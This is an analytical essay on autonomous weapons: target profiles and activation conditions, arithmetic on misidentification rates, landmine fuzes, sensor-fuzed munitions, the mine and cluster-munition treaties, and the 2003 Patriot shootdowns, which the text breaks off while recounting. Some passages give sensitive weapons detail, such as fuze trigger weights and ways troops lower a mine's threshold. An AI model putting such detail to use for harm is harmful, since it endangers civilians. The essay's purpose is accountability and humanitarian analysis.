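# What Operators of Autonomous Weapons Must Understand about Activation Conditions and Misidentification

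## What triggers an autonomous weapon and what its operator must know

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a human has switched it on. Such weapons have existed for decades, and many contain no artificial intelligence. One is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy put into service in 1980 to shoot down missiles approaching its ships. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the gun searches, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also classes mines and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive onto a target, as autonomous weapons.

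After governments had argued for years over a common description of autonomous weapons, a group of government experts meeting in Geneva agreed on one in September 2026. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, gives it as one or more weapons that can identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention.

A person still has to activate an autonomous weapon, and that person needs some idea of what will happen next. Here, "user" means both the operator, who runs the weapon, and the commander, who decides to use it. Users can't tell what the weapon will hit just from knowing its purpose, such as destroying enemy tanks.

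### From sensor to force

Richard Moyes broke the process into stages in *Target Profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, and a machine compares the data with a stored pattern. If the data fit and the weapon's other settings allow it, the weapon applies force at the place and moment of the match, without a person looking at the data first.

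The stored pattern is called the target profile. Designers can define it only in terms of what the weapon's sensors measure, such as weight for many landmines, the shape of a heat source for certain anti-tank munitions, sound for certain torpedoes, and a radar signature for missile defences.

A gun crew or bomber pilot sends a shell or bomb to a place where someone has judged the target will be at a certain time. In Moyes's terms, this applies force to a "where and when". The target can be anything, because nobody has to describe it to a machine. The intelligence may be bad or the shell may land wide, but a human chose the place and time. A sensor-triggered weapon instead applies force to a "what". Its user sets an area and a period, and the objects that appear within them determine exactly where and when each strike happens.

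Armed forces have good reasons to want autonomous weapons, which let them hit targets whose position they do not know, react faster than a person could, keep watch for long stretches, and sometimes use less explosive than they would need to cover a whole area. But the ICRC writes that when users switch on these weapons, they do not choose and probably will not know which person or object will trigger a strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who else it will affect.

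Some guided missiles sit between these two types. A human picks out one vehicle or one radar echo, and the missile's sensors then steer it to that object. The chair of the Geneva group drew the same line in September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. Under the chair's distinction, a human has chosen the target if the attackers themselves determined the particular formation to strike. A weapon still fits the description if the target is a category and the system determines which objects within it to strike. In that case, as Sari describes it, the operator picks the category and the system finds its members. Only the operator's knowledge of the category then connects human judgement to the particular vehicle that gets hit.

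### Purpose, activation conditions and switching on

A weapon's purpose is what its user means to attack, described in ordinary words such as "enemy tanks". Its activation conditions are everything that must be true for the weapon, once switched on, to apply force. They include a match with the target profile and settings such as the area, hours and operating mode.

No sensor measures whether something is an enemy, so designers choose a measurable feature that usually goes with being an enemy tank, such as a hot engine of a certain shape, and the weapon reacts to that feature. *Target profiles and labels*, a podcast by Article 36 (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), describes two layers of translation, in which designers turn a human concept into a pattern of data and the machine then compares real-world data with that pattern. Errors can occur at either step, and a briefing that gives the operator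 only the weapon's purpose does not explain either one.

Some delegations in the Geneva expert group wanted to define autonomous weapons by the purpose they were designed for. The chair recorded that the group did not adopt that wording, and the agreed text bases the definition on what a system can do.

The word "activation" has two meanings. In official texts, it nearly always means that a person switches the weapon on. The US Defense Department's definition, quoted by Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that select and engage targets "once activated". Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, uses the word in the same sense when discussing what an operator can or cannot do after activating a weapon. But people also speak of the weight that activates a mine, and in that sense the victim or vehicle activates the weapon. Minor and colleagues use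 the word both ways within one half-hour conversation.

In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, ICRC scientific adviser Neil Davison writes that a person activates the weapon, but the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike. An operator thoroughly trained in "activation" may know every step for arming the weapon but not know what will set it off.

### Two overlapping sets

Moyes starts by distinguishing the set of things the user intends to attack from the set of things that match the target profile. The sets overlap, but the profile is "always only an approximation of intent", so some objects belong to only one. An object that meets the activation conditions but isn't an intended target is a false positive, and an intended target that fails to meet them is a false negative. The machine cannot distinguish false positives from correct matches, because both produce the data that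 trigger a strike and they differ only in whether the user intended to attack them.

Some autonomous weapons can be triggered by a wider range of unintended objects than others. Moyes suggests that a target profile built from sound recordings of individual enemy warships might match very little else. Anything heavy enough can trigger a mine that reacts to weight.

Moyes's main example is a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines in general. A commander uses it to attack enemy armoured vehicles in an area where civilians also drive. The civilian vehicles have hot engines too, so they match the weapon's target profile. If the commander does not know this, any estimate of expected civilian harm is worthless. Moyes thinks it would be "wholly unsatisfactory" for the commander to plead afterwards that nobody had explained that civilian vehicles fell within the profile. The same commander,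 equally ignorant, could use the weapon against a tank column crossing an empty desert and hit only tanks. Such success can hide the gap in the commander's knowledge for a long time.

Ordinary testing can fail to reveal what will trigger a weapon besides its intended targets. Suppose a manufacturer tests a weapon triggered by engine heat against several types of armoured vehicle, and it strikes every one. The manufacturer then tells the army that the weapon targets armoured vehicles. Every test result supports that statement, but a commander who relies on it may destroy a bus, because the weapon was never tested on anything else. Minor and colleagues point out that a system could be extremely good at identifying tanks as tanks while its users understood very little about what else it would register as a tank. The problem is worse for target profiles produced by machine learning, where even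 the designers may not know which features produce a match.

### What the user has to know

If the two sets never quite coincide, the user has to know about the part of the profile that lies outside the intention. In practice that comes to four things:

1. Which objects meet the activation conditions, including those that nobody means to attack.
2. Which of those objects are in the area, or may come into it while the weapon is on.
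3. What changes with the settings, with time and with movement. A wider area or a longer period takes in more objects, a different mode may admit a different class of them, and what the user knew about the surroundings at the start goes out of date.
4. How far testing supports the answers: which objects the testers tried, how many of them, and in what conditions.

The list leaves out the sensor values. Moyes concedes that a commander in the field need not know the specific readings that make up the profile, only their practical consequences. This is sensible, since few people know how hot a delivery van's engine runs, and a threshold in degrees would not help a commander much. Being told that any lorry that has been driving for half an hour will probably match would help a great deal. But the people who test the weapon and write its instructions must then find this out and pass it on.

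The ICRC sets a higher standard, holding that users must assess every possible strike in advance, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", across the whole area and period of use. Its reason is that people can make legal assessments only before the weapon starts selecting targets by itself. It adds that nobody can assess every possible strike without strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

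Most autonomous weapons in use today have worked under such limits. Militaries generally use them against military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are inherently military, such as missiles or warships. A civilian house can also become a lawful target through its use, purpose or location, but its sensor pattern would not reveal that. Militaries also mostly keep these weapons to places without civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Where nothing else is present that could trigger the weapon, a user can manage with a poor understanding of what else would trigger it. These limits do not always work, and missile defences have shot down civilian aircraft. The limits also weaken as armed forces use the weapons against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of places.

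Apart from mines, nearly all these systems also have an operator who watches in real time and can cancel a strike. This is a real safeguard, but the operator still needs the knowledge on the list, because they must suspect that a match is wrong before they will stop the strike. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. An operator who has learned that the weapon "targets tanks" has little reason to suspect an error when the display shows a tank.

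### How many strikes go wrong

A small calculation shows why it matters so much what else is in the area. Suppose an area contains M military vehicles that the user wants to hit and C civilian vehicles. Let d be the detection rate, the share of the military vehicles that meet the activation conditions, and f the false-positive rate, the share of the civilian vehicles that do. Assume that the weapon strikes every match. On average it then hits Md military vehicles and Cf civilian ones, and the wrong share of its strikes is

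Cf / (Cf + Md).

Even a weapon that looks excellent on its specification sheet can hit more civilian vehicles than military ones if enough civilian vehicles are in the area. Suppose a weapon has a detection rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, and the area contains 20 military vehicles. With 200 civilian vehicles present, it hits 19 military vehicles and 4 civilian ones, so 17 per cent of its strikes are errors. With 2,000 civilian vehicles and the same settings, it hits 19 military vehicles and 40 civilian ones, and the error share rises to 68 per cent. Errors and correct strikes are equal in number at 950 civilian vehicles.

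A false-positive rate of 2 per cent means that the weapon mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets. This is different from the share of strikes that will go wrong, which is what the operator wants to know. The operator cannot calculate that share from the false-positive rate without an estimate of how many civilian vehicles there are.

Moyes's engine-heat weapon is the worst case of the formula. If civilian engines match as readily as military ones, f equals d and the wrong share is C / (C + M), the civilian share of the traffic. With 200 civilian vehicles and 20 military ones, that is 91 per cent, no better than picking vehicles at random. Trials on armoured vehicles alone measure d but not f. A commander who knows only that d is 0.95 cannot tell whether none of the strikes among those 220 vehicles will hit civilian vehicles or nine in ten will.

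If testers drive n civilian vehicles past the sensor and none of them matches, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the false-match rate, f, is below about 3/n. They therefore need about 150 passes without a match to support a claim that f is below 2 per cent, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below one in a thousand. These figures apply only if the test vehicles resemble those in the area of use and are tested in similar weather and with similar loads. A result from a European test range in spring may not apply to old lorries in summer heat.

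C must count every civilian vehicle that comes within reach while the weapon is on, including those that arrive after activation, so it can grow over time. If an area starts with 200 civilian vehicles and a road brings in 100 new ones every hour, 2,000 will have been exposed to the weapon after eighteen hours. If no more military vehicles arrive, the wrong share rises from 17 to 68 per cent without any action by the operator. A commander's careful check of the area at dawn may therefore no longer be accurate later in the day.

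Many munitions can strike only once. Moyes notes that the odds of such a weapon hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on the number of civilian vehicles around it. If the weapon encounters the vehicles in random order, the chance that its single strike hits the wrong one is about the same as the earlier share, 17 per cent in the quieter area and 68 per cent in the busier one. Capping the number of strikes is therefore useful for limiting the damage from misidentification, but it doesn't change the odds that each strike hits the wrong vehicle.

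### The cost of a stricter threshold

An obvious way to avoid striking the wrong target is to require a closer match before the weapon fires. Many systems score how well the data fit the target profile and strike when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, such as civilian vehicles that slightly resemble tanks. It also increases false negatives, because some real tanks fit the profile poorly. Minor and colleagues mention one that stands at the wrong angle or in the shade of a tree.

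The table uses the same 20 military vehicles. The middle row shows the weapon from the example above. The rates in the other two rows are invented to show the direction of the trade-off.

| Threshold | d | f | Military vehicles missed | Wrong strikes, C = 200 | Wrong strikes, C = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 10 of 30 (33%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1 | 4 of 23 (17%) | 40 of 59 (68%) |
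| Strict | 0.80 | 0.005 | 4 | 1 of 17 (6%) | 10 of 26 (38%) |

The strict setting does well in the quiet area. In the busy one, the weapon fails to attack four of the twenty military vehicles, and more than a third of its strikes still hit civilians. Choosing a place or time with fewer civilian vehicles lowers that share without making the weapon any worse at detecting tanks. Moyes similarly concludes that the cruder the profile, the more tightly users have to control where and when the weapon operates.

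An operator cannot assume that the designers favored caution. Such a munition can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the podcast's speakers point out that an army that fires one at a group of enemy tanks does not want it to fall to the ground because the tanks were not quite a close enough match. Buyers therefore have a motive to prefer a weapon that accepts looser matches. The operator needs to know how close a match the weapon requires, or at least what it will miss and what it will wrongly hit.

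Another proposal is to add a second profile for things the weapon must not strike. The weapon would hit anything that matches x unless y, such as the emblem on an ambulance, is close by. Moyes is sceptical. The second profile is also an approximation, and will fail to recognise an ambulance whose markings are covered in mud. The commander must now understand two profiles and how they interact. The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, whereas the second profile protects only what it lists. People may also use a weapon known for sparing ambulances in places where they would not have dared to use it before.

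He does accept simple versions, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, as long as the crew does not treat this as a reason to leave the system running or watch it less closely. He also suggests that operators should ignore such a veto when estimating the harm to civilians. That may be too strict where testers have measured how much the veto lowers f, since a measured reduction should count the same whatever its source. His rule seems right where they have only seen the veto stop an attack on a clearly marked ambulance on a test range.

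## Landmines and sensor-fuzed munitions

A pressure mine has about the simplest activation conditions a weapon can have. It explodes when something presses down hard enough on a spring. Richard Moyes's paper for Article 36 uses round figures of 10 kilograms for an anti-personnel mine and 150 kilograms for an anti-vehicle mine. Real models vary, but a soldier can learn the figure for any of them in a few seconds, without having to understand any software.

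Ten kilograms, the anti-personnel mine's threshold, is roughly the weight of a one-year-old child. Enemy soldiers can therefore set off the mine, but so can friendly soldiers, farmers, nearly every child old enough to walk, sheep, large dogs and almost any vehicle. The anti-vehicle mine's condition excludes most people on foot but still covers cars, buses, tractors, ambulances, cattle and horses, along with tanks and army lorries.

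Neither threshold distinguishes enemies from other people. A threshold of 150 kilograms separates vehicles from pedestrians fairly well, but an army lorry and a grain lorry both exceed it. As with the weapon triggered by engine heat, the share of wrong strikes therefore depends only on who comes by. A soldier who lays a mine on a track may understand this and still not know who will use the track next spring. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) likewise notes that a mine harms whoever triggers it, child or soldier, and anyone nearby.

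Soldiers still need to know what triggers a mine, because a soldier who misunderstands the trigger will put the mine in the wrong place. That mistake is easy to make with anti-vehicle mines.

### Anti-vehicle mines that people can set off

At a meeting hosted by the ICRC in Geneva in March 2001, government experts reviewed the fuzes of anti-vehicle mines type by type. Many of the mines had triggers that a pedestrian could set off. The ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) summarises what the experts said, without necessarily endorsing it.

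| Fuze | What sets it off | What the experts said |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure plate | As little as 10 to 50 kg on some models | A person can set off the most sensitive ones |
| Tripwire | A pull of 1 to 4 kg | Several would class a mine with no other fuze as anti-personnel |
| Breakwire | A footstep that breaks or crushes a wire or cable | Unsuitable as the only fuze |
| Tilt rod | 1.5 to 21 kg against an upright mast | Hard to make safe for people without losing its military use |
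| Magnetic | A large enough mass of metal, or a change in the magnetic field | Would almost certainly fire under a civilian car or a tractor |

For pressure fuzes, some of the experts strongly recommended a minimum of 150 kilograms. One argument for a threshold of about that size was that the lightest military vehicle anyone could think of, a motorbike with a dispatch rider, weighs 175 to 225 kilograms. But the experts warned that the pressure needed in the field can differ greatly from the one the manufacturer gives. People also press harder when they move. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) cites research with Loughborough University in which people who ran, skipped or got down from a truck could far exceed the equivalent of 150 kilograms.

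Someone who drops from a height h and stops over a distance s presses on the ground with an average force of body weight × (1 + h/s). A 75-kilogram person who steps off a half-metre ledge onto one foot and stops over a quarter of a metre therefore exerts an average force equivalent to 225 kilograms, as much as the rider and the motorbike together. A better design also requires the load to be spread along the fuze. One mine that the experts discussed needs 150 to 200 kilograms over 300 millimetres of the fuze, which a foot is much less likely to supply than a wheel or a track.

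Many anti-vehicle mines also carry an anti-handling device, an extra trigger meant to stop enemy troops from lifting the mine. It may be a mercury switch that fires when someone tilts the mine by more than 20 to 40 degrees, or a sensor that reacts to touch. Armies value these devices because even the suspicion of one slows clearance. A child who picks up the mine produces the same signal as an enemy engineer, and the experts in Geneva could not say how to design a device that could tell them apart. The danger is greatest with mines scattered by aircraft or launchers, because they lie on the surface, often under leaves or debris.

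The person laying a mine may not know that handling it can set it off. Human Rights Watch points out that some anti-handling devices are built into the mine and do not have to be deliberately turned on. The American Volcano mine has no internal anti-handling device, but the US manual warns that it may detonate when moved because its magnetic fuze can sense the change of position. A soldier who knows that the mine has no such device could therefore wrongly assume that a farmer can pick it up safely.

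Troops can also change the activation conditions. A munitions database at James Madison University describes an anti-tank mine that normally needs 300 to 400 pounds (136 to 181 kilograms) to set it off, but that soldiers can adjust so that running infantry will set it off. Deminers have reportedly found anti-vehicle mines without their pressure plates, which greatly lowers the threshold, and one Yugoslav tilt rod has a hole for attaching a tripwire. The user needs to know the trigger of the mine actually in the ground, which the manual for that model may not give.

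### How the user's knowledge goes out of date

A user may get all of this right and also check that only enemy troops use the road, but that check covers one day and the mine may work for decades. Once the fighting moves away, no military targets remain, and every strike hits the wrong target, however good the fuze is.

After the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, large numbers of Syrian civilians returned home, putting more people near the same mines. In 2025, casualties in Syria from mines and leftover explosives rose by more than half, to 1,602, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). A landmine researcher quoted in the article attributes the rise to the returns.

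Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) cites the newest *Landmine Monitor*, published on 24 November 2026, which recorded 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025, the most since 2020. Of these, 5,078 were civilians, and half of the civilians of known age were children. The published civilian share of 84 per cent must exclude casualties whose status the researchers could not establish. Even if all of those were soldiers, civilians would still make up 73 per cent of the total.

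These figures are a rough guide to how often mines hit the wrong people. They include unexploded shells and bombs, which are not autonomous weapons. Armies at war also seldom publish their own losses to mines, so the true civilian share may be lower. Improvised mines caused more casualties than any other category, with 1,530 according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*. They also explode when a person or vehicle presses on them or disturbs a tripwire, but their makers don't publish the force needed to set them off.

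Shortening a mine's active life limits the decay but does not end it. In March 2026 someone photographed mines outside Shiraz, Iran, about three miles from a ballistic missile site. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four munitions experts identified them as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, which aircraft scatter with the Gator system. The United States is the only party to that war known to have the system. Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command would not say whether it had dropped the mines.

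The BLU-91/B has a magnetic fuze and three settings for the delay before it destroys itself, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal. The experts thought its likely purpose was to hinder mobile missile launchers. If the Geneva experts were right about magnetic fuzes, a family car would probably set off the mine too. If US aircraft did drop these mines, the planners could not keep residents off the roads before the mines destroyed themselves, though they could choose the delay.

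### Munitions that search for a few seconds

Sensor-fuzed munitions are anti-tank weapons that stay active for seconds or minutes. A shell, rocket or bomb carries several small warheads, called submunitions, to the target area and releases them in the air. Each one scans the ground below and fires at an object that matches its target profile. If it finds none, it destroys itself.

The Swedish-French BONUS is an artillery shell with two submunitions and a range of up to 35 kilometres. According to *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* (Gerhardsson 2002) and BAE Systems' data sheet *155mm BONUS*, each submunition begins to search 175 metres up, falling at 45 metres a second and spinning 15 times a second, with its sensors angled 30 degrees from the axis of spin. The sensors' line of sight therefore first traces a circle about 100 metres in radius, which shrinks by 1.7 metres with each turn as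 the submunition drops 3 metres. In about four seconds, the submunition searches the whole area inside that first circle, about 32,000 square metres. The warhead fires the instant the sensors register a target, which leaves no time for anyone to stop it.

The target profile combines heat and shape. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, explains that the current BONUS measures an object's outline with a laser and treats anything too high, too low or too wide as a non-target. The object must also give off the right infrared signal. The German SMArt 155 also releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute, search about 35,000 square metres each, and use millimetre-wave radar along with infrared. These profiles are far more selective than a weight threshold, though Jenzen-Jones notes that older models in service have only a limited ability to tell civilian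 vehicles from military ones.

The short search is the main protection for civilians. On the road from the earlier example, 100 civilian vehicles arrive every hour, which means 0.1 of a vehicle during the four-second search and two or three more during the shell's flight of a minute or two. Over 30 days, 72,000 would pass a live mine beside the same road. The commander of a BONUS battery can therefore rely on a drone's view of the area from a few minutes ago, which would be useless to whoever laid the mine. One observer can also look over the full three hectares. The warhead fires a single metal slug at one object, so a mistake usually destroys only one vehicle.

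Only the profile protects a bus that is already parked inside the circle. A commander also fires more than one submunition. In Gerhardsson's simulations of sand desert, an even chance of destroying 30 per cent of a group of armoured vehicles required between 6 and 12 shells. That means 12 to 24 separate searches, spread over more ground than a single circle.

Little public evidence shows how often these weapons strike the wrong thing. The most useful figures come from the BONUS qualification test, in which the makers fired 25 submunitions with targets inside the search area. Nineteen detected a target, three gave false alarms, and three destroyed themselves on hitting the ground. So three of the 22 detections, about one in seven, were false. The makers' simulation had predicted four false alarms. If the test rate held in battle, a mission of 12 shells would produce about three.

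With a sample of only 25, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The rate has probably fallen since, because the 2002 slides list only infrared detectors and a laser altimeter, and the current version of the munition also measures the target's outline. The larger gap is that Gerhardsson's slides do not mention civilian vehicles, so a commander cannot learn from them how often the munition would mistake a coach with a hot engine for a target.

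Combat has added little evidence. KNDS's *155mm BONUS* advertises the shell as combat-proven with the French Army, but there seems to be no public count of what it hit. For the older American CBU-105 bomb, Jenzen-Jones quotes an airman who called in 16 of them near Kirkuk in April 2003 and praised the number of enemy vehicles they destroyed. His account records correct strikes, which were what he was looking for. Jenzen-Jones also reproduces a photograph of one of the bomb's warheads on the ground near al-Amar, in Yemen, in 2015. It had apparently neither fired nor destroyed itself, although the weapon has three safety modes for that situation.

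### The rules on mines and cluster munitions

Governments have responded to these weapons in three treaties, each of which leaves a different amount for the user to know.

Amended Protocol II of 1996, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, allows mines but regulates their use. Armies must record where they lay them, and anti-personnel mines that do not switch themselves off must stay inside a marked area that soldiers monitor and fence "to ensure the effective exclusion of civilians from the area". Keeping civilians out prevents false positives that a pressure plate cannot, so the user does not have to predict who will walk past. This protection lasts only while the army maintains it, and Moyes notes that fences decay and that monitors sometimes have to flee.

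The Protocol requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, but up to 10 per cent may lawfully fail to do so. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days. For anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol requires self-destruction only as far as feasible. The experts at the ICRC's meeting saw no real military need for a 30-day lifetime, since armies were moving towards four to six days for scattered anti-vehicle mines. They also doubted that the mechanisms were as reliable as manufacturers predicted.

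The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines rather than regulating them. The ban depends on how a device is triggered. Soldiers may still set off some of the same devices by remote control because a person then decides on each explosion, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, and under the treaty's definition, an anti-handling device does not by itself turn one into an anti-personnel mine. Human Rights Watch reports that campaigners at the time called that provision "the major weakness in the treaty".

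The dispute over sensitive fuzes comes from the word "designed." The treaty covers mines designed to explode through the presence or contact of a person, which refers to the mine's purpose. Human Rights Watch (2022) reports that most member states and the ICRC instead look at activation conditions. If a person can set the device off unintentionally, they consider it an anti-personnel mine whatever its label. That reading is more sensible, because a person's weight acts on the fuze in the same way whatever the designer intended. But governments have applied the definition differently. By 2002 Italy had decided that the MIFF, an air-dropped magnetic mine, was an anti-personnel mine and planned to destroy its stock, while Germany held the same mine and had apparently concluded the opposite.

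The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small explosives, but exempts sensor-fuzed ones that meet all five conditions in the table. Jenzen-Jones applied these conditions to several munitions, with these results for three of them.

| Condition for exemption | SMArt 155 (Germany) | CBU-105 (United States) | RBK-500 SPBE-D (Russia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 submunitions | Yes, 2 | No, 40 | No, 15 |
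| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Yes, 6 to 7 kg | No, 3.4 kg | Yes, 17.3 kg |
| Each designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Outcome | Exempt | Banned | Banned |

Four of the five conditions limit how many warheads come down, how small they can be, and what remains on the ground. Only the third concerns the sensor, and it requires a "single target object" without specifying what kind. A munition that reliably found and destroyed one bus at a time would meet this condition. The exemption is a reasonable way to avoid leaving large numbers of unexploded bomblets, but a commander should not take it as evidence that the weapon can distinguish a bus from a tank. Proposals under discussion in Geneva would also restrict exposure, by limiting the time and area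 in which autonomous weapons operate.

### Europe's return to anti-personnel mines

Five countries on or near Russia's border have left the Mine Ban Treaty, the first members to do so. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), and each withdrawal took effect six months later. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch considers that unlawful because the treaty does not allow suspension in wartime.

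The military case for mines is that they slow an invader down. Analysts made that argument about Ukraine, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025), and Poland cited the Ukrainian experience when it withdrew from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Mines need no crew, which is useful to a defender with a long border and a smaller army. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International objects, in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, that nobody produced data during the withdrawal to show that anti-personnel mines had held up Russian troops. He says military experts credit a whole series of defensive belts instead. Both claims could be true, since mines are normally one layer of such a belt, but there is no public evidence of how much anti-personnel mines add to the other layers.

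The five countries have given up a ban, but Amended Protocol II still binds them to rules about fences, records and self-destruction. Those rules suit a planned minefield on a closed border, where the army knows who is present and can keep everyone else out, but they suit newer ways of laying mines much less well. Both Russian and Ukrainian forces have dropped anti-personnel mines from drones. Russian forces did so in and around the city of Kherson, where Human Rights Watch says they killed dozens of civilians and injured hundreds.

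## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its activation conditions are set in software, unlike a mine's weight threshold, and its crew sees only the resulting symbol on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as missiles, killing three airmen.

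### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van, from which two people ran the air battle in 2003. The radar follows each object in the sky, and operators call the record of its movement a track. The computer compares every track with stored criteria and labels it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the criteria for hostile missiles cover the flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. This is a coded radio question from the battery that equipment aboard a friendly aircraft answers automatically.

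A review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's job in the Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles and that it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. A crew therefore had little reason to shoot at an object shown on its screen as an aircraft, but could fire at once if the screen showed the same object as an anti-radiation missile.

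How much the crew then decides depends on the operating mode. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Patriot is an autonomous weapon system, in the sense used here, only in automatic mode. Hawley calls this mode mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence what the computer does.

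Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more crowded air, where the computer is much more likely to mislabel a track. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army was confident in the system afterward.

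Crews also had reason to fear holding fire. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a US barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

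### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second aircraft of a pair. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet, about 5,500 metres. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply and launched. The Patriot missile killed both men aboard the Tornado instantly.

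The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were so broad that an aircraft could match them. They were based on the many different such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them as it began descending towards its base. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria can miss real targets, but here they would have done so only if Iraq had possessed a missile that nobody expected.

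The board attributed the lack of a reply to a separate problem, a fault in the Tornado's IFF, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any signal during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the wrong label and the launch. The battery could not try Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because it did not have the codes loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

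The battery also had no direct link to battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, a term that here refers to the missing link and not to automatic fire. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the air traffic.

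The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but its training had focused on generic threats and neglected Iraq's actual weapons and how to recognize false alarms. The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

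Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The difference from the British figure of one minute matters because a crew could query a neighbouring battery in a minute but could hardly read the screen in ten seconds. The British figure seems more reliable, since the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions his number only in passing.

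Other causes lay outside the van. The rules of engagement were too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had mislabelled. The return procedures did not allow for the Patriots' positions and likely arcs of fire, and the instructions to aircrew on flying without IFF were misleading. The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense," within the rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

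### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. The system could then label and track a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot operators near Karbala believed they had detected a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, it was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. Ding writes that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such a track.

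The tactical director at the battalion command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, it switched on its seeker, which found White's aircraft instead.

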